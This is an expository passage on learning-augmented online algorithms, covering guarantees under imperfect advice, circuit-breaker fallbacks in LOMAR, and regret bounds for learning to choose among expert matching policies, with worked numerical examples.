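### Small errors and unproved safeguards

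An algorithm with an optimal pair of guarantees can still perform badly when the advice is slightly wrong. *Learning-Augmented Algorithms* gives the example of one-way trading, in which someone converts money at changing exchange rates. Suppose a seller has a forecast that the highest price will be 100 and waits for exactly that price. The seller gets the best price if the forecast is right, but if the highest price turns out to be 99, the seller never accepts it and has to sell at the end for whatever is on offer.

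Jin and Ma's guarantee avoids part of this difficulty because their C is a fraction of what the advice would actually have earned. With R = 0.5, if the advice earns 80% of OPT, the program earns at least 0.914 × 0.8, or about 73%, of OPT. The guarantee falls gradually as the advice gets worse, but it doesn't limit how much a small forecast error can worsen the advice.

LOMAR has no guarantee of this kind. Experiments are the only evidence of where its performance falls between the floor and the learned policy's own performance. A designer should therefore also test the system with slightly altered inputs, such as rewards that are a few percent too high or a few extra arrivals.

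The survey also warns that not every safety mechanism comes with a proven guarantee. Engineers often add a circuit breaker, which hands control to a trusted algorithm when performance drops, but monitoring performance or running a baseline alongside the system does not by itself guarantee a competitive ratio. In the earlier example with capacities of 30, a breaker that switches to Greedy once the total falls below half of Greedy's would act only after item a was full, too late to prevent the shortfall.

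Such a mechanism can still be useful in operation. The survey recommends reporting how often it intervenes, along with the reward, any violations and the monitoring overhead. For LOMAR, the intervention rate is the share of proposals that the switch rejects. A sudden rise in this rate could be an early sign that the inputs have changed, but it wouldn't be proof.

### Learning to choose among several experts

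Li and colleagues also leave open how to use several experts or learned policies in LOMAR. *Online Matching via Reinforcement Learning* (Mignacco, Jonckheere and Stoltz, 2025) uses several trusted algorithms as experts. Its program learns which expert to follow in each situation, rather than a new policy for individual assignments.

The method estimates each expert's *advantage* in a state, which is how much the program would gain by following that expert for one step and then returning to its current mixture. It adds up these estimates over successive updates and gives more weight to experts with higher sums. In one version, the weight is proportional to e raised to η times the sum, where η sets how quickly the weights change as the sums change. If two experts have sums of 3 and 1 and η = 0.5, the program follows the first 73% of the time in that state.

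Mignacco and colleagues bound the regret relative to the best mixture of the experts, which is at least as good as the best single expert. On average over T updates, the expected shortfall is at most

ε/(1 − γ) + B_T/((1 − γ)²T).

Here γ is the discount factor, ε is the largest bias in the estimated advantages, and B_T grows roughly with √(T ln K) for K experts. For example, suppose γ is 0.9 and the reward at each step is at most 1, so no policy's total discounted reward can exceed 10. With four experts and unbiased estimates, the bound on the average shortfall is 1.2 after 10,000 updates and 0.12 after a million. A bias of 0.01 adds 0.1 to the bound, regardless of the number of updates.

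One of their simulations modelled organ exchange with four blood types and three levels of urgency. One expert served the longest queue and another chose the match with the highest immediate payoff. The learned combination of the two did better than either alone. With three experts, the learned combination quickly matched the best one. A policy learned directly over the 27 possible actions improved quickly at first and then levelled off.

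Low regret does not guarantee a minimum reward on each instance. The bound applies to expected rewards averaged over the whole learning period, so early results can be poor. Choosing only among trusted experts doesn't prevent bad results either. Suppose one expert assigns only morning arrivals and another only afternoon arrivals. Each earns a reasonable amount alone, but a program that follows the afternoon expert in the morning and the morning expert in the afternoon earns nothing. *Learning-Augmented Algorithms* also notes that low regret against experts that lack guarantees gives no worst-case guarantee.

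A designer can get both by letting the learned combination make the proposals and using LOMAR's switch to protect a share of one trusted expert's reward. The guarantee still holds because the proof covers any source of proposals. But the program must simulate the trusted expert, which would be difficult in organ exchange. If the program has already matched a patient whom the expert would have kept waiting, nobody can observe how long that patient would have stayed on the list or how urgent the case would have become.
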